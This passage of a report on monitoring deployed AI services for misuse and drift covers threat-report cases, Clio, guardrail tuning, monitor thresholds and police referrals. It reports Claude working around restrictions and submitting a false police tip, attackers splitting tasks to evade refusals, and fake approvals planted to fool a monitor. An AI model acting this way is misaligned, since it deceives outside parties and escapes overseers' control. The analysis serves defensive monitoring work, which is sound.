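| Fake local news sites | Simultaneous articles, shared hosting | At least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages | Ban; Anthropic shared identifying details |
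| Russian-run radio propaganda in the Central African Republic | Tip from researchers | Daily production | Ban; new automated detections |
| Fake grassroots posts in Kenya | Tip from OpenAI | Batches of 50 posts | Ban; new automated detections |
| Platform for virologists | Blocked grant application | Dozens of researchers | Bans in May 2026; operator back within days |
| Political hacking with stolen API keys | None | One month; access to at least 14 organisations | Anthropic stopped the campaign |
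| Dating apps with AI personas | None | At least 25,000 people in two weeks | Bans; Anthropic told other AI companies, Apple and Google |

### Campaigns that look harmless up close

In the dating-app case, even reading every conversation perfectly might not have exposed the fraud. A Chinese studio ran more than 20 apps that it advertised as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 AI personas, which sent about 2.36 million messages. The studio's system prompt looked like one for an ordinary role-play or companion app, and the model had no information that users were paying to talk to what they believed were real people. Most of the accounts came through known reseller networks, so a provider had a better chance of catching them by checking how they signed up than by reading their conversations.

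A purchasing manager in Moscow was similarly hard to spot. The manager used Claude to request quotes, look up suppliers and draft tender documents, all routine purchasing work. The purpose was to route goods to Russian defence customers through other countries, which became clear when the manager had Claude write briefings for a director about avoiding European trade controls. In another case, Anthropic linked nine accounts to a small Russian team building software for armed drones, but eight of the accounts were used only for ordinary freelance work.

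Splitting up a task also helps attackers get past the model's own refusals. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian user who was developing spyware, but refused less consistently when the user divided the work into small web-development jobs over several sessions. Isak and Dressman saw the same pattern in their experiments.

Bans often only interrupt these operations. One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to mass-produce fake news. Anthropic also accuses the Chinese company Alibaba of collecting Claude's answers on a huge scale to train its own models, which is known as distillation. When Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second group. A consultant in Mali had already used Claude to build a national surveillance system that runs on local models, so closing the account stopped further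 development but didn't switch the system off.

### Studying usage without reading every conversation

Investigators need to know where to look, but reading millions of private conversations would be slow and intrusive. Anthropic's Clio, which Tamkin and colleagues introduced in 2024, gives them an overview in five steps:

1. Summarise. A model writes a short summary of each conversation and leaves out names and other private details.
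2. Cluster. The system turns the summaries into embeddings and groups those with similar meanings.
3. Label. A model reads a sample from each group and gives the group a title and description.
4. Suppress. The system drops groups with too few accounts or conversations, since a description of a small group could identify somebody.
5. Review. Another model checks the remaining descriptions for private information before analysts see them.

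Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on nearly 20,000 synthetic conversations whose topics they knew. It recovered the topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. This measures how well Clio sorts conversations by topic, not how well it finds misuse. A 6% error rate can badly distort the count for a rare topic. Suppose a million conversations cover 20 topics, and one of these, with only 1,000 conversations, is a kind of fraud. If Clio sorts 6% of all conversations wrongly and spreads them evenly over the other topics, about 3,200 harmless conversations end up in the fraud group, making it look about four times its true size. Real errors probably fall mostly between similar topics, so some rare topics would be inflated less than this and others more.

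Clio can reveal coordination that doesn't show up in single conversations. It helped Anthropic find a network of accounts that used similarly worded prompts to produce search-engine spam. It also showed where the company's other classifiers raised false alarms, for example on job seekers who pasted in their own CVs and on players of fantasy games who described fights. When Clio is used for safety work, authorised staff can trace a group of conversations back to the accounts involved, which the ordinary privacy-preserving version prevents.

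Clio's protection for small groups also hides small groups of attackers. If it suppressed every group with fewer than 50 accounts, the 29-account Bangladeshi operation would either disappear from the results or merge into a larger group about writing news in Bengali. The dating apps sent enough messages to form a large group, but its label would probably be something like "romantic role-play", which wouldn't show that the users had been deceived. Summaries also lose the order of events, so an analyst can't see that an account asked about a company's login page on Monday and about moving large files on Tuesday.

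Clio is better suited to finding patterns afterwards than to stopping an attack because, as Brown and colleagues point out, regrouping all past conversations for every new request would be too slow.

### What a deployer knows about its own users

A provider sees an account, but the deployer knows who is using it and what their job requires. If an employee of the furniture shop asks the assistant to export every customer's address, the provider can't tell whether this is normal. The shop knows whether the request came from the person who prints the Christmas catalogue or from a warehouse worker who has never needed the customer list.

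The table gives some signs the shop could look for. Each can have an innocent explanation, so the last column gives ways the shop could check.

| Sign | Possible innocent explanation | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Activity at 3 a.m. | A scheduled job, or an employee abroad | Compare with the job schedule and ask the employee |
| A jump in spending | A sale or a new feature | Compare the bill with the shop's own request log |
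| The assistant opens unrelated customer records | A poor search result | Compare the records with the order in the conversation |
| A first call to a new tool or website | A software update | Look for an approved change |
| Someone switches on a new AI service | A trial by another department | Ask who approved it |

*Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) reports Google's finding that attackers steal access to paid AI services and computing power. In one case, an intruder switched on AI services in a victim's cloud account and tried to raise its usage limits. The account owner could see both signs of misuse in the administrative records before any unusual bill arrived.

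Such records have to reach somebody quickly. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes another attack in which AI agents helped break into a cloud system, then plan, build and run a campaign to collect passwords. All of this took less than six hours, so a daily report could easily have arrived after the campaign was over.

Slow theft is harder to notice. The political hacker in the first table rotated between stolen API keys for a month, which mixed the attack traffic with that of the keys' owners. Anthropic also reports that criminals spent about three weeks using a key stolen from another victim. In both cases, the requests appeared to the provider to come from a legitimate customer, who might have been blamed for them.

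Suppose the shop spends an average of $40 a day on its assistant, with a standard deviation of $8, and a thief adds $8 a day. The Shewhart chart described earlier would take about 44 days on average to raise an alarm, which is longer than the hacker's campaign lasted. The CUSUM chart would take about 10 days.

The shop can do better by comparing its own request log with the provider's usage records. If its application logged 12,000 requests last month but the provider recorded 14,500, somebody else probably sent the other 2,500, though the shop should first rule out automatic retries and forgotten programs of its own. This comparison can expose even a thief who makes few requests, as long as the shop logs every request it sends.

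A hijacked internal tool would pass a check on whether requests come from the company, because they do. In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The Record reported that the FBI blamed North Korea. According to Futurism's report on Binance's own investigation, the attackers had prepared for months, using methods that included sham job interviews, and had hijacked an AI tool. The security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post that this tool, which belonged to Binance, was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI.

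To a provider, a hijacked tool may look like a trusted customer doing its usual work. But the deployer can compare each action with the tool's purpose. If the furniture shop's refund assistant starts reading employees' passwords, the shop can tell something is wrong without knowing who is behind it.

### Resold and substituted models

Some attackers buy access from resellers. CyberScoop reported on 24 November 2026 that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people who combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to commercial ones. The centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

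Both routes leave gaps in the providers' records. Someone who runs an open model on their own computer leaves no record with any AI company. Someone who buys access from a reseller appears under the reseller's account, together with its other customers. For example, Anthropic found one reseller account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers and exchanged tens of thousands of messages within days.

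Buyers of resold access can also be victims. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group sold cheap access to "Claude", secretly sent the requests to another model and installed software that stole the buyers' real Anthropic logins. It then sold those logins to other resellers. Underground sellers also disguise commercial models as independent ones. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a service that was presented as an independent model but relied on commercial ones.

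Anthropic accuses two well-known model developers of secretly substituting Claude for their own models. Over ten days, it counted almost 300,000 customer requests to Moonshot's Kimi models that Moonshot had forwarded to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. Moonshot showed customers Claude's answers and saved at least some of them to train its own models. Some of the forwarded requests contained working passwords and internal code from other companies.

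Anthropic describes a similar practice at DeepSeek, which looked for requests from coding harnesses such as Claude Code and forwarded some of them to Claude. A deployer that sent its probes to DeepSeek's API without a harness would therefore probably have reached DeepSeek's own model every time and concluded that nothing was wrong. It would have had to test through the harness, as with the changes to Claude Code.

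As in the audit of unofficial resellers, the substitute wasn't always a weaker model. Most of Moonshot's forwarded requests went to Opus, one of Anthropic's strongest models, so customers may well have received better answers than they paid for. Testing only for a drop in quality would have missed the substitution and the data leak that came with it.

### A false police tip

In October 2026, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, a review of incidents in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the effects minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

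In one of these incidents, in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam. Anthropic detected and reported the submission about two months later, a delay the police called "unacceptable". Fortune and The Business Times covered the case.

Anthropic could reconstruct the incident so long afterwards because there was a record of Claude's actions. But nobody acted on the record for two months, so it didn't help the police during that time. If the tip had looked more believable, officers could have spent those months investigating it.

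No user had asked for a false tip, so this incident wasn't misuse. A monitor for malicious users would probably have missed it, but a monitor of the agent's actions could have detected a form submitted to an outside website. A deployer can set its software to report every form the agent submits to a site it hasn't used before. The furniture shop's assistant should almost never trigger this rule, so someone could read every report the same day.

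### From case reports to rates of misuse

Threat reports aren't designed to measure how common misuse is. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It had found them through automated safeguards and investigations. Nobody can calculate a rate of misuse from that count without knowing the number of active accounts and the share of misuse that escaped detection.

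Let B be the number of banned accounts, v the share of those bans that were correct, and r the share of all misusing accounts that the company caught. The true number of misusing accounts is then

N = B v / r

If 90% of the 832 bans were correct and the company caught 90% of the misusing accounts, there were 832 such accounts. If it caught only 10%, there were about 7,500. Neither the share of bans that were correct nor the share of misusing accounts caught is known, so 832 bans are compatible with both totals.

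The number of accounts can also differ from the number of people using them. If everyone behind the 832 accounts had used as many as the Bangladeshi operator did, the accounts would belong to only 29 people. Reseller accounts have the opposite effect, because dozens of people can use a single one.

In principle, a company could estimate how many cases it misses by comparing two ways of finding them. Biologists estimate animal populations this way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Suppose automated detection finds 80 groups, outside tips identify 20, and 10 groups appear on both lists. Automated detection found half of the groups identified by tips, so it probably catches about half of all groups, which would put the total at about 160. But this works only if the two methods are independent. If careful groups tend to avoid both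 the classifiers and the attention of journalists, the estimate will be too low.

Definitions of misuse also differ. The contents of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) list scams, covert influence operations and an attempt to target people online. None of the case titles refers to hacking, but OpenAI chose which cases to publish, so this doesn't show that hackers avoid its models. Anthropic counts distillation by competing AI companies as misuse and attributes about 190 million exchanges to five of them, roughly 80 times the number of messages it counted from the dating apps. A total that included distillation would be a poor measure of fraud, espionage or other misuse.

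Some bans depend on where a user lives. Two researchers who worked on toxins and venoms lost their accounts for using Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Anthropic doesn't claim that any of the scientists in its biology cases intended harm. It separately searched 30 days of activity linked to state institutions in hostile countries and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. The same work by a scientist in a supported country might never have led to an investigation.

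Comparing one year's report with the next is also risky. Anthropic's latest report adds a category for conventional weapons, with six cases. More people may have begun to use Claude for weapons development, or the company may have become better at finding them. Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote in November 2026 that attackers were increasingly moving from simple prompts to systems of autonomous agents. Google has information from many investigations and can recognise such a shift, but this information doesn't establish what share of attackers has made it.

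Some misuse is identified only after its results turn up outside the provider's records. In its May report, Google Threat Intelligence Group described criminals who planned to exploit a previously unknown software flaw. Google concluded that an AI model had helped write their code because it included tutorial-like comments and an invented severity score. It doesn't believe the model was its own Gemini. Another provider may have logged the conversation without recognising the misuse, or the criminals may have used an open model that nobody monitored.

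Providers rarely publish how often they wrongly flag or ban someone. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (Gabani, 2026) found a similar gap in published research on language models that detect or investigate fraud. None of the 18 sources on fraud gave a clear delay or cost per decision, or showed whether cases rated at, say, 80% risk turned out to be fraud 80% of the time. This is partly because details that help researchers judge a detector can also help criminals avoid it. But a company could publish its false positive rate without revealing how its detector works.

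To estimate how common misuse is, a company would have to review a random sample of all its conversations, including those no detector flagged. Measuring rare misuse requires a large sample. If reviewers read 3,000 random conversations and find no misuse, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/3,000, or 0.1%. On a service with a million conversations a day, there could still be up to about 1,000 harmful ones daily.

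The same calculation works for a deployer, which has fewer conversations and knows its own rules better. If the furniture shop has 5,000 conversations a month and an employee finds no misuse in a random 300, the rate is probably below 1%, or 50 conversations. The shop would learn more about costly misuse by also reviewing every conversation in which the assistant paid out more than $200 than by doubling the random sample. It should count those conversations separately because they aren't typical of the rest.

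## From an alert to a changed guardrail

Suppose the furniture shop gets two alerts in one week. On Monday, its probes return answers that differ from the stored ones. On Wednesday, its misuse monitor flags a customer who has received four refunds in ten days. After each alert, the shop has to find out what happened and decide whether to change a guardrail, which is a rule, filter, permission or review step that limits what the assistant may do.

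### Responding to suspected drift

The shop first repeats the test with fresh requests. If one test gives a false alarm 0.2% of the time and errors are independent, the chance that both tests give false alarms is 1 in 250,000. A repeat that raises no alarm is less conclusive, because some faults come and go. During Anthropic's 2025 routing fault, follow-up requests tended to go to the same servers, so the shop should repeat the test at different times of day and, if possible, from a second account.

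Next, the shop sends the same probes by a second route, such as straight to the provider instead of through the relay. It has to compare each route's answers with that route's own past answers, because two routes often differ even when nothing is wrong with either. So it needs to have probed the second route before the problem began.

Then the shop runs its panel of 340 past conversations through the whole assistant and reads every task whose result flipped. If eight results got worse and three got better, the score falls by only 1.5 percentage points, which could easily be chance. But if all eight failures concern damaged goods, the shop knows to investigate how the assistant handles those cases.

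| Result | Likely source | First remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Probes changed only through the relay | The relay | Go direct or change relay |
| Probes changed on both routes, panel worse | The provider's model, filters or servers | Pin an older version if one exists, and send the provider examples |
| Probes unchanged, panel worse | The shop's harness, prompt or documents | Restore the last version that worked |
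| Probes and panel unchanged, live results worse | The customers' questions | Add the new kinds of question to the panel |
| Probes changed, panel unchanged | A change that doesn't affect ordinary tasks | Test the guardrails, then set a new baseline |

If the shop's own software seems to be the source, the shop can undo recent changes one at a time. Anthropic found the harmful brevity instruction in Claude Code's system prompt this way in April 2026. The instruction caused harm in combination with other changes to the prompt, so adding it alone to an old prompt might have shown no effect. It is therefore safer to start from the current prompt and remove lines.

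Removing each line of a 20-line prompt in turn and testing the result on 340 tasks takes 6,800 runs. If only one line causes the problem, the shop can find it in five rounds, or 1,700 runs, by removing half of the remaining suspect lines each time. However, a prompt missing half its lines may fail for other reasons.

Faults are harder to separate when several occur at once. Anthropic's three changes to Claude Code affected different users on different dates, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. The shop should split its results by model, harness version and length of conversation before it averages them. Costs can also provide a clue. Some Claude Code users complained that their usage limits ran out too quickly, and Anthropic believes the bug that deleted earlier reasoning was responsible, because it also stopped the service from reusing stored work.

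During the investigation, the shop can send refund disputes to its staff. The permanent fix depends on who controls the faulty layer. The shop can roll back its own prompt and documents, and its harness if the older release still works. If an alias has moved to a newer model, the shop can pin the previous version until the provider retires it, but a pin won't undo a stricter filter or repair a faulty server. Switching supplier means rerunning the panel and the guardrail tests on the new service. A shop that can't close its support desk for a few days should therefore test a second supplier in advance.

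If the change is harmless, the shop can accept it and store new reference answers so that later tests don't all raise the same alarm. It should also keep the old answers, because a series of small changes can add up to a large one.

### Guardrails tuned to the old model

The panel measures ordinary work, so its results may not drop even when a guardrail has stopped working. Suppose the shop's filter gives each of the assistant's answers a risk score, and its threshold flags 85% of harmful conversations and 1% of harmless ones. The provider then changes the model, and the new phrasing of its answers raises all scores by half a standard deviation. If the scores follow a bell curve, the filter now flags 3.4% of harmless conversations, or about 170 out of 5,000 a month instead of 50.

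If the scores fall by half a standard deviation instead, the filter catches only 70% of harmful conversations. False alarms also drop to about 12 a month, so the shop might think the filter has improved.

Keyword filters are especially fragile. A rule that searches for "I have issued a refund" will miss a model that writes "the money is on its way", just as Dai and colleagues' old list of refusal phrases no longer worked for GPT-5.

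The guardrail may itself be a third-party model, which adds another source of error. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) cites results in which Flan-T5 and OPT-IML labelled too little text as abusive, while LLaMA-2-Chat and GPT-3.5 labelled too much. Each model erred in the same direction across several datasets and prompts. These models are old, and the results come from labelling text rather than from replacing a model inside a live filter. Still, if a shop had tuned its threshold to a lenient model and the provider replaced that model with a cautious one, the shop would probably start to block honest customers.

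A limit in ordinary code, such as a rule that the refund tool can't pay more than $200 without an employee's approval, doesn't depend on how the model writes. But a new model might split a $300 refund into two payments of $150, which the old one never did, so the shop has to test these limits as well.

Every confirmed drift alert should therefore trigger a test of the guardrails on stored attacks and on stored harmless requests that resemble attacks. If a shop tested only the attacks, a guardrail that blocks everything would pass. The harmless requests might include an angry customer's threat to leave a bad review, or a locksmith's question about how a cabinet lock works.

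Changes to the shop's own prompt need the same test. Anthropic wrote its instruction about brevity for Opus 4.7, which tends to be wordy, but the instruction also reached users of two older models. The company now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. It has also told its developers to apply model-specific instructions only to the intended model, and it introduces riskier changes gradually.

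### Responding to suspected misuse

The customer who was flagged on Wednesday claimed four times that a table had arrived with a cracked leg. Each refund was slightly under $200, so no employee had to approve it.

The shop should first save the complete traces before its systems delete them. It needs both sides of each conversation, the photographs, the tool calls and their results, and the versions of the model, prompt and policy page in use at the time. Without these, nobody can tell whether the customer deceived the assistant or the assistant offered money that the customer hadn't asked for.

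An employee then reads the traces alongside the order history. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a similar step, in which trained reviewers look at a flagged exchange along with the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, pass the case on for closer review or find a violation. The shop's order history, which OpenAI's reviewers would lack, might show that the customer is a café that bought 12 tables from the bad batch, which would make four claims unsurprising. The employee should also check whether the assistant was following an instruction hidden in an attachment or a review, because then the customer may be innocent.

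Until the review is finished, the shop can stop the assistant from issuing refunds to this customer and send any further claims to staff. This delays an honest customer by a day or so and prevents a dishonest one from getting more money. Suspending the account does more harm if the suspicion is wrong, so the shop should usually wait for evidence, such as the employee finding that all four photographs show the same table. But the shop should revoke a stolen API key immediately and investigate afterwards, since the thief can keep using the key until it is revoked.

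Reviewers make mistakes, so a suspended customer needs a way to object. OpenAI lets users appeal its decisions. When it bans a user, it may also close their other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones.

The provider can do little about a faked photograph, but it should hear about a prompt that defeats its filters or a planted instruction that could work on other deployers' assistants. According to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, the company responds to reports from users and other outsiders. A useful report includes the time, the model's name, the customer's pseudonym and the shortest exchange that reproduces the problem.

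Finally, the shop adds the case to its guardrail tests, together with a harmless counterpart such as the café's claims. If the shop also uses the case to adjust the filter, it should set aside a few variants for testing. Otherwise, it will learn only that the filter recognises the case used to adjust it.

### Evidence that feedback improves defences

Some detectors can use a new case without retraining. Kath and colleagues describe one such detector, LLM-Sentry, which checks for jailbreaks using a collection of malicious and harmless prompts that human reviewers keep adding to.

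Other studies retrain the filter itself. In *Rapid Response* (2024), Peng, Michael and colleagues showed their defences one example of each jailbreaking strategy and had a model generate many similar attacks. The best method, which retrained a filter on these generated attacks, cut the attack success rate by a factor of more than 240 for attacks like those it had seen and more than 15 for less similar ones. Blocking every request would lower the success rate even further, so a deployer also has to count the harmless requests that a retrained filter blocks.

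The generated variants also need checking. Kath and colleagues cite work in which models toned down abusive text when explaining it, leaving out the words a detector needed to learn from. In other work, some models refused to produce certain kinds of harmful text. A filter trained on such material would be weakest against the attacks the generating model avoided.

Anthropic trains its constitutional classifiers on synthetic examples based on a written list of permitted and forbidden content. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) reduced the success rate of jailbreaks in automated tests from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals on real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, which would mean 19 more refusals for a shop with 5,000 conversations a month. The two-stage successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, refused 0.05% of real traffic, or two or three conversations out of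 5,000. But its design also differs, so we can't credit the improvement to new training examples alone.

The stateful monitor looks for related requests across accounts. Six attackers spent two months trying to defeat it, making more than 100,000 attacks in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user identities. Their attacks led Brown and colleagues to repair how the monitor groups requests and stores evidence.

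In some sessions, attackers wrote fake approvals and fake classifier results into their messages, hoping that the model reviewing the evidence would believe them. The monitor caught 528 of these 644 sessions, or 82%. It also caught all 29 sessions that split a harmful task into steps within one conversation, though with so few sessions the true miss rate could still be about 10%. These figures combine results from successive versions of the monitor, so they don't show how much the repairs helped or how the repairs changed the number of wrongly refused requests. A customer could try the same trick on the shop, so if a model reads transcripts to look for fraud, the shop should test it on a customer who writes "fraud check passed".

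### Setting the threshold

After any change to a filter, somebody has to decide how high a score must be to trigger a review. With N conversations a month, of which a share h are harmful, a monitor with recall r and false positive rate f has an expected monthly cost of

cost = N h (1 − r) M + N (1 − h) f F

where M is the cost of a miss and F is the cost of a false alarm. Suppose that 20 of the shop's 5,000 monthly conversations are refund fraud. A miss costs $150. A false alarm costs $4, for five minutes of an employee's time and the annoyance of a customer who has to wait.

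| Threshold | Fraud caught | Harmless conversations flagged | Misses | False alarms | Monthly cost | Time to review all flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 10% | 1 | 498 | $2,142 | 43 hours |
| Medium | 85% | 3% | 3 | 149 | $1,048 | 14 hours |
| High | 60% | 0.5% | 8 | 25 | $1,300 | 3 hours |

The medium threshold is the cheapest of the three, and it stays the cheapest as long as a miss costs between about $100 and $700. If a miss costs more than that, the low threshold is cheaper, so the shop might use it for conversations about expensive sofas.

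The calculation assumes that someone reads every flag. If the shop's employee has only ten hours a month, they can read 120 flags, but the medium threshold produces 166. The employee should start with the flags that have the largest expected loss, which is the probability of fraud times the amount at stake. A flag with a 20% chance of fraud on a $900 sofa (an expected loss of $180) comes before one with a 50% chance on a $60 lamp ($30).

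The threshold should also depend on what happens after a flag. A false alarm that delays a refund by an hour does much less harm than one that closes an honest customer's account, so the shop should require stronger evidence before it suspends anyone.

Brown and colleagues faced the same trade-off. Making their monitor more sensitive raised the share of attacks caught from 65.8% to 85.0%, but also raised the share of harmless conversations refused from 1.47% to 4.30%. On their 50 attacks and 27,200 harmless conversations, the more sensitive setting would catch about ten more attacks and wrongly refuse about 770 more conversations, or about 80 for each additional attack caught. A provider that expects an attack to shut down a hospital would accept that many wrong refusals, but few would accept them to stop a faked refund claim. Attacks are rarer in real traffic, so there would be even more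 wrong refusals for each additional attack caught.

### When to tell the police

The possible harms are hardest to compare when a conversation suggests that someone may be about to hurt others. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight people, six of them at a secondary school, and then herself. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that about 25 others were hurt. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police.

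OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. After an automated system detected the account, human reviewers considered whether it broke the rules and whether to refer it to the police. They banned the account but did not refer it, because they did not see the "credible and imminent planning" that the company required for a referral. CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) also reports that staff had considered contacting the police. After the attacker's name became public, OpenAI discovered a second account, which its system for recognising banned users had missed.

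The monitor therefore worked in June 2025, and the outcome depended on the threshold for referral. OpenAI has since relaxed that threshold. It no longer requires a user to mention all of a target, a method and a time before it sees a risk of imminent violence, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025.

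British Columbia is suing OpenAI in California for failing to notify the police, according to the Rossland Telegraph's *Attorney General’s statement on B.C. filing legal action against OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town, but the province's premier called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", according to DW.

The safety argument for referral is that a ban does little to stop someone planning violence, because the person can open another account, as this attacker did. The police may know about earlier threats or access to weapons, and unlike an AI company, they can visit the person. When many lives are at stake, even a small probability of violence can justify a referral under the cost formula.

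The privacy argument starts from how rare such attackers are. Suppose a service has 500 million users, 100 of whom are planning an attack. A referral process that catches 90 of them and wrongly reports one harmless user in 100,000 would still send the police to about 5,000 harmless people. Some would be novelists, and others would be people in distress who had described a violent thought to a chatbot because they didn't dare tell anyone else. An unexpected police visit can frighten or endanger them, and people who hear about such visits may stop asking for help.

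A referral also gives the company much discretion. Under its policy on government requests, OpenAI (2026) discloses user data only in response to valid legal process or in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury. When OpenAI contacts the police on its own initiative, its staff decide whether the danger is serious enough. Such referrals are now common. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 28 emergency requests from governments in the first half of 2026, whereas the company made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter alone.

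These referrals are still rare. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, and 200 referrals among that many would be one for every 2.5 million people. But nobody outside OpenAI can tell how many were justified. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that OpenAI did not publish the countries involved, the number of arrests or a figure for any earlier quarter.

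Rijo describes a case that OpenAI cites as a success, in which a Brazilian farmer was accused of using ChatGPT to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil. The authorities there held the man for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet and forbade him to approach his son. The referral may have saved the child's life. But the man's lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI handed over only the man's messages, without ChatGPT's replies, which could change how a reader understands them.

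*ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027, but the company hasn't committed to particular figures. *An AI Transparency Act for Canada* (Geist, 2026) argues that the law should require AI companies to publish their rules for escalating such cases, along with yearly figures on the user data that governments and police demand. This would let the public debate the threshold without reading anyone's conversations.

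Outsiders still can't judge the decision of June 2025 because they haven't seen what the attacker wrote. OpenAI is contesting an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents (The Canadian Press, 2026). In November, it asked a court to dismiss lawsuits over the shooting and keep the chat records sealed. It argues that conversations with AI deserve the same free-speech protection as books and video games, McIntyre (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*. No one knows whether a police visit in June would have prevented the attack the following February.

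A deployer may face the same decision with less time and no experts. If a customer tells the furniture shop's assistant that he will stab the driver who delivers his table on Friday, the provider sees the threat but only a pseudonym for the customer, while the shop knows his name, his address and which driver is due to go there. The shop should decide beforehand which employee can call the police at any hour, and that person should be able to cancel the delivery immediately, even though the threat may turn out to be a joke.

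## Who is expected to monitor, report and disclose

Most of the monitoring described so far is voluntary. The furniture shop chooses to run its panel, and AI companies mostly choose which incidents to publish. Some laws now require monitoring or reporting, but few apply to a business that rents a model for ordinary customer service, so its contract matters more.

### What practitioners told NIST

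In April and May 2025, NIST held three online workshops on what people monitor after deployment and what stops them. Its staff also reviewed 87 papers. Rao and colleagues published the results in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. The workshops had 33, 26 and 157 attendees, which adds up to 216, but the document also gives the total as more than 250.

Two reviewers sorted the remarks and excerpts into six categories of monitoring: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. Behaviour drift falls mostly under functionality and misuse under security.

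Complaints about a lack of trusted standards came up in every category. Attendees didn't know what to measure, whether anyone had assessed the commercial monitoring tools, or what to do when a tool found an anomaly. Companies also share information poorly. Developers often don't know how people use their models unless a deployer monitors this and tells them. Deployers said they couldn't see what third-party applications did with their data, or which AI services their own staff used through personal accounts. Some people didn't know whether to report odd model behaviour in the same way as a security flaw.

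A consultation like this can show that experienced people run into a problem and reveal problems that researchers have neglected. For example, human factors took up a larger share of the workshop remarks than of the literature. But it can't show how common a problem is, because NIST chose whom to invite to the two small workshops and asked attendees for gaps and barriers. At the largest workshop, about 84 of the 157 attendees described themselves as academic researchers and about 42 as deployers or distribution platforms (they could pick several roles).

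The number of categories isn't a finding either. Early on, NIST staff gave three language models a set of abstracts, asked them for a taxonomy, and said about six categories should be enough. Staff and attendees later revised the result. The literature search ended in June 2025, before most of the experiments described earlier were published. NIST did not test any remedies.

One attendee asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" The law answers this for some systems.

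### Legal duties in December 2026

"Provider" has a different meaning in the EU AI Act than in this report. Under the Act, a provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into service under their own name. A firm that sells recruitment software built on a rented model is therefore the provider of that software, even though it is only a customer of the model company. Such a firm is called the seller in the table and the discussion of EU law.

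| Rule | Who must act | Trigger and duty | Time limit | Does it bind a deployer of a rented service? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Monitor the system, report risks and serious incidents, keep logs | Immediately for serious incidents; logs for at least six months | Yes, from December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems |
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Sellers of high-risk systems | Collect and analyse performance data | For the system's whole life | Only if it counts as the seller |
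| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Sellers of high-risk systems | Report serious incidents to the authorities | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for widespread breaches or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Only if it counts as the seller or can't reach the seller |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Federal agencies | Manage the risks of high-impact AI or stop using it | Practices in place by 3 April 2026 | Yes, if it is a federal agency |
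| US memorandum M-25-22 | Federal agencies that buy AI | Put monitoring and other protections into contracts | Solicitations since October 2025 | Agencies directly, suppliers through their contracts |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Report critical safety incidents to the state | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No |

The three EU articles apply only to high-risk systems and have no practical effect yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponing them entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The trade association Leaseurope gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms the postponement.

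The furniture shop's refund assistant will probably never count as high-risk, but the National Law Review lists employment and credit assessment among the stand-alone uses that the rules cover. If the shop rents a service that ranks job applicants or decides who may pay for a sofa in instalments, the shop must comply with Article 26. If it builds the ranking tool itself from a general-purpose chatbot, it counts as the seller under Article 25 and also takes on the duties in Articles 72 and 73.

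Article 26 requires the deployer to monitor the system on the basis of the seller's instructions for use. If those instructions barely mention changed behaviour, the deployer has little guidance on what to check. The reporting duties are clearer. A deployer that has reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must inform the seller and the authorities, and suspend its use.

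Since August 2025, the makers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, have already had to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. These reports go to regulators, so a deployer may never hear of them. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists a larger enforcement role for that office among July's changes.

### Rules for US federal agencies

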